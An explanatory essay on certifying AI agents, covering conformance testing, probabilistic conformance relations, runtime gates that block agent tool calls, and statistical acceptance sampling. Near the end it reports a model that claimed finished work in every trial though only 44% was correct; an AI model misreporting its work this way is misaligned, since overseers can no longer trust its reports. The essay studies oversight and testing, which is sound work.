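# Why AI agents resist certification by fixed test suites

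## What a conformance certificate claims and what it assumes

An AI agent is a system in which a learned model chooses actions, such as messages and calls to software tools, over several steps. Some agents now buy, sell and book on behalf of companies, and a company that lets another firm's agent into its ordering system would like a third party to vouch for the agent first. Communications software has an established process for this. A laboratory runs a fixed test suite, a set of tests with expected results that is settled before testing and is the same for every applicant. If the software passes, a certification body issues a certificate. Checking an implementation's observable behaviour against a written specification in this way is called conformance testing, and telephone equipment and login devices go through it. The method suits learned agents poorly, mostly because of what it assumes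 about the system being tested.

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent from different developers exchange messages until they agree on a delivery or give up. Each then writes a record to its own company's database, listing the goods, quantity, price, date and address if they agreed. One complete execution is a run of the pair, or an encounter. An encounter is acceptable if the two records match, and two records of "no agreement" count as matching. It fails if they differ, for instance if the buyer's database holds a delivery on 3 April and the seller's holds one on 4 March. This criterion is undemanding, since it ignores whether the price was good, but a failure costs somebody money and a simple program can detect it.

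### A small protocol and its tests

Without agents, the two companies would connect their ordering systems through a protocol, a fixed set of messages with rules for answering them. In a very small protocol, the buyer's program can send the seller's server two messages, "offer" and "confirm", and the server is always in one of two states.

| State of the server | Answer to "offer" | Answer to "confirm" |
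|---|---|---|
| Idle | "noted", becomes pending | "refused", stays idle |
| Pending | "noted", stays pending | "booked", becomes idle |

The specification also describes an optional third message, "cancel".

Much of the vocabulary for testing such a server comes from Recommendation X.290, a general method published by the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU-T, 1995). The supplier first fills in a protocol implementation conformance statement (PICS), a questionnaire about which capabilities and options the product supports. If the supplier answers "no" for "cancel", the laboratory checks that the specification permits this combination of answers, then drops the tests for "cancel" and keeps the rest.

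Each test case has a purpose, usually a single requirement written in prose, such as "an idle server refuses a confirm". It also lists the steps for checking that requirement: bring the server to idle, send "confirm", and wait for the answer. ITU-T wants the test case to be complete enough to determine a verdict for every outcome a tester could observe. In this example, the verdict is "pass" if the server answers "refused" and "fail" if it answers "booked". It is "inconclusive" if the outcome supports neither verdict, for example because the line dropped before an answer arrived. The laboratory then lists the test cases and their verdicts in a report.

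Certification is an administrative procedure that may follow testing, and ITU-T leaves it outside X.290. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-sharing initiative, follows the international standard ISO/IEC 17000 in defining certification as third-party attestation. Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines an attestation as a statement that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of specified requirements, and adds that it carries no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. A certificate for the ordering server would therefore state that a named version met stated criteria under stated conditions. It would describe past results, but the people who rely on it want to know how the server will handle next month's orders.

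A conformance certificate supports only a modest claim, even about past behavior. Conformance testing under X.290 leaves out performance, robustness and reliability. ITU-T also concedes that testing cannot guarantee conformance, because tests can detect errors but cannot show their absence. Passing the tests gives confidence that the product behaves correctly in representative instances of communication.

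### One product against a specification, two products against each other

A conformance test involves only one product. *Conformance Testing*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, describes a set-up in which the product is connected to a dedicated test system with full control over the messages it sends. The laboratory can therefore try invalid messages as well as correct ones.

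An interoperability test joins two or more real products and checks whether a task works from end to end. The sample test in ETSI's *Interoperability Testing* has twenty steps and covers the transfer of a telephone call between three users, A, B and C. Among other things, the testers check that C can hear A only after the transfer. The testers use only functions available to an ordinary user, so they cannot deliberately cause a protocol error.

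Two products can each conform and still fail to work together. Suppose the ordering specification requires a date in every offer but doesn't fix the order of day and month. A British buyer's program writes 03/04 for 3 April, and an American seller's server books it as 4 March. Both products pass every conformance test because no requirement covers the order of day and month. ITU-T therefore treats conformance as necessary but not sufficient for interworking, and recommends trials between the actual products.

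Some certification schemes require both conformance and interoperability testing. In the scheme described in *Functional Certification*, from FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind a family of passwordless login standards, the vendor first runs conformance tests with the scheme's tools. The product then goes through interoperability testing before the vendor can submit it for certification. Under FIDO Alliance's *Interoperability Testing*, each login server at an event tests with every authenticator present (the device or software that proves the user's identity). A product that fails with some partner can still pass the event if its maker shows that the product's own non-conformance did not cause the failure, so products are still judged against the written specification even when they are tested with each other.

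### When a finite suite is enough

A buyer's program can send the ordering server infinitely many sequences of offers and confirms, and without further assumptions no finite list of tests can show that the server handles them all correctly. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N messages, a faulty server can behave correctly for N messages and go wrong on the next. A finite suite can be complete, meaning it exposes every faulty implementation, only relative to an assumption about which faulty implementations are possible. The classical assumption is a limit on the number of states an implementation can have.

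Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, used that assumption to develop a test method now known as the W-method. (Vasilevskii reached the same result independently.) Each test brings the machine to a chosen state, tries one message there, and then sends input whose answer reveals which state the machine ended up in. The ordering server starts idle, and one offer moves it to pending. Sending "confirm" tells the two states apart, because the server refuses it when idle and books when pending. Three tests are enough to try both messages in both states, once any test that is just the beginning of a longer one is dropped. The server is reset to idle before each test.

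| Messages sent | Correct answers | What the last answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| confirm, confirm | refused, refused | A refused confirm leaves the server idle |
| offer, offer, confirm | noted, noted, booked | A second offer leaves it pending |
| offer, confirm, confirm | noted, booked, refused | A booking returns it to idle |

Suppose a server passes all three tests, and the tester knows that it has at most two states. It responds to "confirm" differently at the start and after an offer, so it must have exactly two, and the tests have reached both. They have also tried every message in each state and identified the state that followed. The eight messages in these tests are therefore enough to establish how the server will answer every sequence of any length.

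The argument needs the limit of two, and loosening the limit is expensive. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, who extend the method to non-deterministic machines, write the classical suite as

C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W

Here C is the set of sequences that reach each state, Σ^(≤k+1) is the set of all sequences of up to k+1 messages, and W is the set of sequences that tell states apart. The number k is how many more states the implementation may have than the specification. For the ordering server, the formula gives 3 × 2^k tests after redundant ones are removed, which is three for k = 0, six for k = 1, and 3,072 for k = 10. The base, 2, is the number of different messages. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the general growth as |S|² × |I|^(k+1), up to a constant factor, for a specification with |S| states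 and |I| inputs. With thirteen messages instead of two, each extra state multiplies that figure by thirteen.

To set the limit, Chow relied on human judgement to estimate how many states the correct design might need. Chow's method checked designs on paper against a specification. On a process-control module with five states and four inputs, 48 test sequences exposed a subtle sequencing error that a suite covering every branch of the design could have missed. Later work tests a finished black box and limits the number of states in the implementation. Vaandrager and Melse consider a small limit unrealistic for a black box, since every additional yes/no variable in a program can double its number of states.

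A faulty machine can pass every test if the assumed limit on its number of states is too low. Vaandrager and Melse illustrate this with a turnstile that has the same two-state table as the ordering server, with "insert coin" in place of "offer" and "push" in place of "confirm". An existing method produces five tests for the turnstile that expose every faulty machine with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse construct a faulty machine with five states that passes all five tests but goes wrong on coin, push, coin, push, which is equivalent to the ordering server processing the first order but not the second.

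The W-method's six tests for the same limit include that sequence, and a result by Vaandrager and Melse explains why. They proved that W-method suites also expose any faulty machine whose states all lie within k messages of the ones that the tester already knows how to reach. These machines can be far larger than the original limit allowed. For a model of a TCP server (software that manages internet connections) with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 includes machines with up to 9,309 states. The guarantee still depends on an assumption, now about where faults are. That assumption is appealing because a programmer who works from a state table is likely to make mistakes near the states in that table.

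### What has to hold for a past result to count

Nobody can draw such a table for the seller's agent. Its language model receives a text containing the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. From this it computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at zero the software always picks the most probable token, though identical runs can still differ. This repeats until the tokens form a message to the buyer's agent or a tool call such as "record delivery: 40 chairs, 3 April". A surrounding program sends the message or executes the call, adds the result to the text and starts the cycle again. The agent's closest equivalent to a state is this whole growing text, so counting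 its states is of no practical use to a tester.

Lee and Yannakakis observe in *Conformance Testing* that the testing problem cannot be solved without assumptions, and they list the usual ones for finite-state machines. A certificate that people will rely on after the test needs a somewhat broader set. Protocol engineers can usually make these five assumptions hold, at least roughly.

- Responses repeat. ITU-T wants repeated executions of a test case under the same conditions to lead to the same verdict, while admitting that a complete suite may not produce identical outcomes twice. An agent can record the right date on one run and the wrong one on the next, after receiving exactly the same opening message.

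- The set of inputs is bounded. Lee and Yannakakis assume that the implementation accepts the same finite list of inputs as the specification, which is what allowed three tests to try everything the ordering server could receive. The seller's agent accepts any sentence that a buyer's agent can write.

- The version is frozen. The implementation must not change during the experiment, and FIDO Alliance extends the rule by forbidding changes between the conformance tests and the interoperability event. An agent's developer may replace the underlying model every few months, which can alter its behaviour everywhere at once.

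- The specification decides every verdict. For the ordering server, "booked" in the idle state is wrong and there is nothing to discuss. No document settles in advance whether "Thursday should work for us" commits an agent to Thursday, and comparing the two final records gets round this only in part, since both agents may record the same misunderstanding.

- A shared standard stands in for all partners. A server that follows the ordering protocol has in effect been prepared for every buyer's program that follows it too, apart from gaps like the date format. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language have no standard that fixes what their sentences mean, so a seller's agent that did well with one developer's buyer may still misread the next one.

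## The case for keeping fixed test suites

The five assumptions fail for the seller's agent as a whole, but much of that agent is ordinary software. A program around the language model checks the partner's credentials, wraps the model's sentences in messages, unwraps the replies, and handles errors and dropped connections. A laboratory can test this program with a fixed suite and certify it without certifying the agent's judgement. The message formats, permitted sequences and error codes are finite whatever model the developer uses. The result remains valid if the developer changes the model but not the surrounding program. Readers of the certificate can look up exactly which requirements it covers.

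### What a current suite covers

Developers already run suites of this kind. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents (through "clients") to tools and data (on "servers"). The project that maintains it released the current version on 28 July 2026 and counts nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version removed sessions. Each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities, so testers have fewer states to reach.

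Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* tests clients and servers separately. To test a client, the framework starts a test server, runs the client against it, and checks the recorded messages against the specification. To test a server, it connects as a client and sends test requests. The server tests cover listing and calling tools, managing resources and prompts, and the opening handshake that older versions used. The client tests mostly cover authentication, which accounted for 195 of the 205 client-side checks in one set of results from the MCP Java SDK project. The framework's example client is a script that selects its behaviour based on the name of the test, so no language model is involved.

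The test suite for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) grows with the protocol. tower-mcp, a library for building MCP software, passes 114 server checks and 399 client checks for the July 2026 version, up from 39 and 311 for the November 2025 version. Under a 2026 rule, a change to the protocol's observable behaviour becomes final only when tests accompany it. A file must list every "must" and "should" in the change, with either a check or a reason for leaving it out. The tests cover only behaviour visible from outside, such as messages, status codes and login redirects. One reason for the rule was that late tests had sometimes revealed disagreements between two "compliant" libraries. Carleton (2026), an MCP maintainer, describes the July version as the first to require such tests, and introduces a hosted service for testing deployed clients and servers.

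The buyer's and seller's agents would more likely talk to each other through another standard, A2A (Agent-to-Agent). The A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, written for version 0.3.0, reads the "agent card" on which a developer declares the agent's capabilities. It makes the tests for those capabilities mandatory and skips the tests for any others, much as ITU-T's questionnaire decides which tests apply.

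Interface tests find faults. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, turned the written rules of five agent protocols into finite models and searched them for sequences that violate a security principle. They then replayed such sequences in 42 tests against real libraries and servers. For instance, the MCP specification required servers to sanitize tool outputs, but the reference library did no sanitizing.

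### Conformance without identical runs

One objection to all this is that an agent may give different answers to the same message. That alone is no obstacle, because test theory has long had a definition of conformance that leaves room for variation. Suppose the seller has warehouses in Leeds and York, and a revised specification for the ordering server lets it answer an offer with either "noted, Leeds" or "noted, York". The classical input/output conformance relation, ioco, which goes back to Tretmans, says that an implementation i conforms to a specification s if

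for every trace σ of s: out_i(σ) ⊆ out_s(σ)

A trace σ is a sequence of messages and answers, and out(σ) is the set of outputs that can follow it. Silence counts as an output, so a server that fails to give a required answer has still produced an output. The specification permits two outputs after the trace "offer", and the results for four possible servers are as follows.

| What the server does after "offer" | Does it conform? |
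|---|---|
| Names Leeds on some runs and York on others | Yes |
| Always names Leeds | Yes, since one permitted answer is a subset of two |
| Usually names Leeds, occasionally answers "booked" | No, "booked" is outside the set |
| Usually names York, occasionally stays silent | No, silence is outside the set |

A tester sees only one output per run, so they have to repeat the test to catch the occasional "booked", but each run still ends in a clear verdict.

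Under ioco the server that always names Leeds conforms, even if the company wanted to share the work between its warehouses. Gerhold and Stoelinga (2015), in *ioco theory for probabilistic automata*, close this gap by putting probabilities into the specification. Their relation, pioco, compares probability distributions over traces. For every length k and every distribution H over traces of length k that the specification allows, it requires

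outcont(H, i, k) ⊆ outcont(H, s, k)

where outcont collects the ways of extending H by one more output. Suppose the specification now demands Leeds and York with probability ½ each. Every extension that it allows after "offer" splits evenly between the two, and the always-Leeds server's extension doesn't, so that server no longer conforms. For specifications and implementations without probabilities, Gerhold and Stoelinga prove that pioco and ioco agree.

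In a pioco test, the tester resets the server and repeats the test many times. The server fails if it ever gives an output outside the permitted set. The tester then compares the observed frequencies with the specified probabilities. Gerhold and Stoelinga work this out for a fair coin, and the same calculation applies to a server that should name Leeds and York equally often. With 100 runs and a 5% significance level, the server must name Leeds between 40 and 60 times to pass. A correct server will occasionally fail by chance, and the number of runs determines how small a bias the test can detect. Gerhold and Stoelinga present this as a first step, and left a working tool and proofs of the test method's soundness and completeness for later.

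### The missing specification

Both relations require an implementation that accepts any input at any time, which a language-model agent does. They also require a finite-state specification that defines which outputs may follow each trace, and nobody has one for a negotiation.

Suppose the buyer's agent asks, "Could you do 40 chairs by next Friday?" A competent seller's agent might accept, ask for the address, quote a price or point out that Friday is a holiday, each in countless wordings. A tester would have to decide whether each possible reply was permitted, given everything the two agents had written before. For pioco, the tester would also need the right probability for each reply. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". Different replies to one query can be equally acceptable,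 and which ones are acceptable may depend on the phrasing or on who is asking. The paper also finds no widely accepted standard for when a test suite for an agent is thorough enough. Forcing the model to answer identically every time wouldn't supply the missing specification, since somebody would still have to judge that answer.

The specification becomes finite again if it classifies outputs by type (a well-formed text message, a completed task, an error) and not by wording. At that level, ioco applies to an agent as well as it does to any server. The MCP and A2A suites work at roughly this level. The following encounter shows what they miss.

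On Wednesday 1 April the buyer's agent writes, "Please deliver 40 chairs next Friday." The seller's agent replies, "Confirmed, 40 chairs next Friday." The buyer's agent records the delivery date as 10 April, the Friday of the following week, while the seller's agent records it as 3 April, the coming Friday. The encounter has failed even though neither agent broke a rule of the protocol. Both messages were well formed, came from authenticated senders and arrived in a permitted order, and both database entries are valid dates.

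One more sentence in the specification would have prevented the earlier 03/04 mix-up, but free text can be ambiguous in too many ways for a specification to cover them all. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 agent protocols and found mature support for delivering and structuring messages, but little for clarifying or verifying their meaning. Their example is "Book a flight to Springfield", which MCP and A2A will deliver without establishing which Springfield is meant. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the same problem with an A2A message that is "syntactically perfect" but leaves the receiving agent to guess what "New York" covers. Version 1.0 of A2A hasn't changed this. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, points out that an agent's advertised skills are still only names, tags and examples, with no defined meaning.

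### Narrowing what the agent may do

Defenders of fixed suites can reasonably reply that if an agent's behaviour is too open to specify, it can be restricted until it is specifiable. The two companies could let their agents chat freely but require every deal to end with a form. The seller's agent fills in the goods, quantity, price, date and address, writing the date in the format 2026-04-03. The buyer's agent either rejects the form or returns an exact copy marked "accepted". Each company's database records a delivery only from a form accepted this way.

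The exchange of forms is now a small protocol with a finite specification. A fixed suite can test whether both programs compare the copies correctly, refuse an altered form and recover from a lost acceptance. If both programs conform to the specification, the 3 April/10 April mismatch can't occur, whatever the models write to each other.

An encounter can count as acceptable even if the agents have misunderstood each other. The buyer's model may accept a form with the wrong delivery date, 3 April, so that both databases hold the same error. The buyer's staff then find out when a lorry arrives a week early. Still, the certified part of the system has worked as certified, and the cause lies on the buyer's side, where the company can look for it.

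Narrowing has been tried before. KQML and FIPA-ACL, two languages for software agents from around the turn of the century, used fixed vocabularies to give messages a formal meaning. Yuan and colleagues judge that they were too rigid and too expensive to maintain for open-ended use, and they see the looser modern protocols as trading meaning for flexibility. A form for chair deliveries is much less ambitious than a general language for agents, so it may well avoid these problems. But each new kind of deal needs a new form, and somebody has to get all the companies to adopt it.

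### Enforcing written rules while the agent runs

A company can also let the agent choose freely and put a gate, which is a conventional program, between the model and its tools. The gate inspects each tool call before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. Because the gate follows written rules, a laboratory can test it as it would test the ordering server.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, worked out which rules such a gate can enforce perfectly, meaning that it blocks every violation and never interferes with a run that would have kept the rule. Each rule must be a safety property, which means that any run that breaks it does so at a definite step and nothing later can repair the violation. The gate must also be able to tell, from the actions so far, whether the next action would break the rule. A daily spending cap for each supplier qualifies because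 the gate can keep a running total and block any order that would exceed the cap.

Ray's example of a rule that no gate can enforce is "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". When the agent proposes a payment, there is no way to tell whether a confirmation will follow. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation follows, nobody can take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it disrupts the runs in which the confirmation would have come. A company could instead require confirmation before payment, which a gate can enforce, but its suppliers would have to accept working in that order.

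Rules about meaning are harder to enforce. "Never record a date that the partner has not agreed to" is simple to enforce if the partner agrees by accepting a form. In a free conversation, the gate needs a judge, often another language model, to decide whether "next Friday is fine" amounts to agreement on 10 April, and the judge will make mistakes. Ray applies a classical result from statistics to show that, for any given rate of missed violations, no combination of judges working from the same information can reduce the rate of wrongly blocked actions below a certain minimum. A certificate for such a gate would have to include both error rates, which a list of passed tests doesn't provide.

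### What the restrictions cost

Ray defines a gate's loss of usefulness as the probability that it alters an action, given that the action complied with the rules. Measurements of how much gates hinder agents in practice disagree. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports trials on 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks in which blocking violations preserved task success. Mean running time changed by less than 7% and the cost of using the models by less than 4%. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a gate that refused 4.6 calls per harmless episode and 2.4 per episode that contained an attack. In that experiment, the gate mainly hindered traffic that would not have broken a rule, but the agent used a small model with three billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to stronger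 models.

Some gates even raise task success. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), gates did so by blocking calls that would have silently corrupted data and made the task impossible to recover. *Soteria* (2026) combines a gate with a verified plan that shows the agent how to continue after a refusal. It achieved 1.7 times the average task success of the best competing methods with no violations, although people had to formalize some of the rules by hand. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured gates on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found no significant effect.

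The zero violations are the least surprising of these results, since the gate blocks every call that breaks a written rule. Whether the agent still completes its tasks depends on the model, the rules and what the agent does after a refusal. Ray shows that logs from an agent without a gate may not be enough to predict this, because blocking one action changes what the agent proposes next. The certifier would have to run the agent with the gate in place.

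*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, attributes full conformance to one enforcement approach, and only in closed domains. It also warns that blocking individual unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the whole task ends safely. In the delivery example, a gate can cause the failure. Suppose the seller's agent writes "Confirmed" and then tries to record 400 chairs, but its gate blocks the entry because the limit is 100. The buyer's database now holds a delivery that the seller's does not. To prevent this, the gate must control both the confirmation and the database entry, which it can do reliably only if the confirmation is a form.

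An agent that may close deals only through a form is still useful. It can decide what to order, compare suppliers and haggle over the price, but it can't agree to split a delivery around a holiday, or to take scratched chairs at a discount, unless the form has a field for it. A company would have to hand deals that don't fit the form to a person, so how much it gives up by using a certifiable agent depends largely on how common those deals are.

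## The case for statistical acceptance criteria

If the two companies find forms too restrictive and let their agents close deals in free conversation, some encounters will end in mismatched records, and no gate will catch them all. The companies can still estimate how often that happens. Supporters of statistical acceptance criteria want the certificate to state an upper limit on the agent's failure rate and how strong the evidence for that limit is. The failure rate is the probability that a run drawn from a stated population of tasks ends unacceptably. A buyer who places 1,000 orders a month through an agent with a certified limit of 1% can expect at most about ten mismatches a month, and can weigh their cost against the savings from using the agent.

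### What a single pass is worth

A laboratory can usually run a conformance test once, because a server that answers correctly today will answer correctly tomorrow. With agents, the result of a single run depends much more on chance. An agent that passes each of 100 tests with probability 0.99 passes them all with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, so a laboratory that runs the suite once will probably reject it. If the scheme allows three attempts, the same agent passes at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.37)³, or 75%, and the certificate doesn't show how many attempts the developer needed.

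Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For the suite above, pass@3 is 75% and pass^3 is 5%. The paper *τ-Bench* introduced pass^k as a measure of reliability, along with a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

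*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises testers to choose the measure whose definition of failure resembles failure in the deployment. The pass@k measure suits a programmer who can run a coding agent three times and keep the version that works. Every run counts for the buyer and seller, because nobody notices a mismatched record until the lorry arrives on the wrong day or not at all.

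*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. It suggests that an organization could require an agent to meet minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before moving it from a pilot into production. Someone then has to show that the agent meets those thresholds, and manufacturers have long had methods for showing that their products meet similar ones.

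### Plans that allow no failures

A factory that buys bolts by the crate can't test every bolt, so it tests a sample and follows a rule fixed in advance. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, describes such a plan with two numbers, the sample size n and the largest number of defective items c the sample can contain if the crate is to be accepted. A laboratory testing an agent inspects runs instead of bolts. Because an agent can produce runs without end, it is more like the machine that makes the bolts than like a crate of them. The method still applies, since the standard described in BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* is meant primarily for samples taken from a process.

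The simplest plan allows no failures at all. If the agent fails with probability p and the runs are independent, it completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The laboratory wants this probability to be no more than some small α when p is at the stated limit:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

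The consumer's risk, α, is the probability that a plan accepts an agent whose failure rate is at the limit. Setting α to 5% corresponds to 95% confidence. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the price of one complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, which gives a rough idea of what it would cost to certify an agent to each limit.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free runs needed | Cost at $5 to $15 a run |
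|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $1,500 to $4,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $15,000 to $45,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $150,000 to $450,000 |

The number of runs required is roughly three divided by the limit, so dividing the limit by ten makes the test ten times longer, and very low limits become impractical to test.

The "95% confidence" of the 299-run plan guarantees only that a given agent at the limit has at most a 5% chance of being certified. It doesn't mean that 95% of certified agents are below the limit, because that share depends on which agents apply. Suppose nine applicants in ten fail 1% of the time and the tenth fails 0.1% of the time. The plan rejects most of the bad agents, but there are so many of them that they still receive 38% of the certificates. If only one applicant in five is bad, that share falls to under 2%.

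That guarantee holds only for a single attempt. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 14% chance of passing if it is allowed three attempts. If the developer can keep running the agent until it succeeds 299 times in a row, it will always pass eventually, and an agent that fails 1% of the time will need about 1,900 runs on average. A certification body therefore has to count every attempt, including those the developer would rather not report.

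### The developer's side of the risk

The 299-run plan protects the buyer well, but it can reject a developer's agent that is well within the 1% limit. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, but the plan accepts it with probability 0.999^299, or 74%. The other 26% is the producer's risk, the probability of rejecting a system that is good enough. To pass 95% of the time, the agent would need a failure rate of about 0.017%, roughly a sixtieth of the limit.

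A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good agent. All three plans in this table have just under a 5% chance of accepting an agent whose failure rate is at the 1% limit, so they protect the buyer equally well.

| Runs | Failures allowed | Accepts an agent that fails 0.3% of the time | Accepts an agent that fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 41% | 74% |
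| 473 | 1 | 59% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 71% | 97% |

Quality engineers plot the probability of acceptance against the failure rate, and call the result an operating characteristic curve. A longer test has a steeper curve and so separates good agents from bad ones more sharply.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% has that rate whether or not a failure appears in the sample, so a plan that requires zero failures partly rewards luck. Buyers may still dislike the idea of certifying an agent that failed in front of the tester. ISO (1991), in an older standard on sampling plans, describes the purpose of such plans as commercial. Rejections put "economic and psychological pressure" on suppliers to deliver goods that will very probably pass, while a fixed upper limit on the chance of accepting poor goods protects the customer. The pressure works only if good suppliers pass.

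A better reason to hesitate over an allowed failure is that failures differ in severity. Ordering 4,000 chairs when the buyer wanted 40 is much worse than recording a delivery one day late. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. An acceptance plan can set a separate limit for each kind of failure and check them all on the same runs. The laboratory might accept one wrong date in 473 runs but no order above the spending cap. Separate limits wouldn't make large errors any rarer, and 473 runs without one would only show, with 95% confidence, that they occur in fewer than about 0.6% of runs.

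### Stopping early

If the first 50 runs contain ten failures, there is little point in continuing to 473. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the tester decide after every run whether to accept, reject or continue. The tester chooses two failure rates in advance, one low enough to accept and one high enough to reject, and a risk of error for each. For example, the tester might choose rates of 1% and 3%, with both risks at 5%.

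After each run, the tester divides the probability of the results so far if the agent fails 3% of the time by their probability if it fails 1% of the time. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The tester rejects the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. If the agent never fails, the tester accepts it after 145 runs, the smallest n for which (0.97/0.99)^n is no more than 1/19. Each failure cancels the effect of about 54 successes.

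| Failures so far | Accept at run | Reject if they all occur within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | – |
| 1 | 200 | – |
| 2 | 254 | – |
| 3 | 309 | 20 runs |
| 4 | 364 | 75 runs |

The test takes an average of roughly 290 runs for an agent that fails 1% of the time and 200 for one that fails 3% of the time. A fixed sample with the same two risks needs about 490, by the usual normal approximation. The average is highest, at about 390, for agents that fail about 1.8% of the time, because their results don't consistently favour either acceptance or rejection. An individual test can take more than 490 runs, so the current international standard for sequential plans (ISO, 2017) includes a curtailment value, the number of runs at which the tester stops and decides even if the results are still inconclusive.

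A laboratory that only wanted to rule out a 3% failure rate could use a zero-failure plan with 99 runs instead of 145. But that plan would have only a 37% chance of accepting an agent that fails 1% of the time. The sequential test uses its extra runs to reduce the risk of rejecting such an agent. The gap between the two failure rates affects the number of runs even more. In an example from Accendo Reliability, a reliability-engineering site, the rates are 1% and 5%, the consumer's risk is 10%, and the test accepts after 55 failure-free runs.

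Early stopping makes the order of the tasks important. If the list begins with 200 simple orders and leaves the awkward ones, with public holidays and split deliveries, until later, the agent may pass at run 145 without having handled any of the awkward ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies sequential methods to language-model evaluations, therefore makes random task order one of its two critical assumptions.

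That paper takes a Bayesian approach. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with each run. The conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, so it stays valid whatever rule the tester used to stop. This is convenient for researchers, who usually want to measure performance precisely and can stop once the estimate is narrow enough. It suits certification less well, because the developer and the buyer would have to agree on a prior, and a developer who is confident in the product will want one that favors low failure rates. Wald's test needs no prior, but the tester has to follow the stopping rule chosen at the start.

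### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay*, by the independent researcher Bhardwaj, builds many of these methods into open-source software for developers. The software mainly checks whether an agent has become worse after a change, and it returns one of three verdicts. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's pass rate from a series of runs. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the required rate falls inside the interval, the verdict is "inconclusive". With a required rate of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, or 90 of 100, gets "inconclusive". An agent that succeeds in 180 of 200 passes, because the lower end of its interval is just above 85%.

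An inconclusive verdict here means that the tester has too few runs, which can happen even when every run has a clear outcome. ITU-T's verdict of the same name applies to a single run. A tester who keeps adding runs and recalculating the interval until the agent passes will accept bad agents more than 5% of the time. *AgentAssay* includes a version of Wald's sequential test for testers who want to look at the results as they arrive.

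Bhardwaj evaluated the software in 7,605 runs with five models on shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, at a total cost of $227. The sequential test needed 22 runs per check instead of the fixed sample's 100, and the mean cost of a check fell 78%, from $0.287 to $0.064.

I would not expect that saving to carry over to most agents.

The agents passed every run in these experiments, and a sequential test always stops at the same run when the agent never fails. In Bhardwaj's worked example, a sequential test of an agent that passes 90% of the time would need about 52 runs instead of 109. The tasks were also small, with models producing between about 100 and 560 tokens per run, a few paragraphs at most, so the costs are a poor guide to what a long negotiation would cost.

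The perfect pass rate also meant that neither method had a drop to detect. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents are still in preparation. The software did detect changes in behaviour. It turns the record of each run (tools called, number of steps, length of the output and so on) into a list of numbers and tests whether these "fingerprints" have shifted. Adding fingerprints to the sequential test detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, while the pass rate alone revealed none. A certifier could use such a shift as a reason to look more closely, but it isn't a failure, since an agent that has started to write longer messages may still record every delivery correctly.

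Bhardwaj gives about 100 runs as the number needed to detect a drop of ten percentage points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. For a fall from 90% to 80%, that is enough only if the old rate is known exactly. Usually the old rate is estimated from runs of the old version, so chance affects both sides of the comparison. The paper's two formulas then give about 190 and 215 runs for each version, or around 400 in total. Certification against a fixed limit doesn't need the extra runs, because nobody has to estimate the limit.

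### When the judge makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the tester can tell a failed run from a successful one. This is easy in the delivery example, where a short program compares the two records. But a buyer might want a stricter criterion, such as that the agent never agreed to something its company would have refused. To check that, a person or a language model has to read the conversation, and both make mistakes. The tester can't rely on the agent's own account either. Jarmak reports that one model submitted finished work in 100% of its trials, but an external check found only 44% of those submissions correct.

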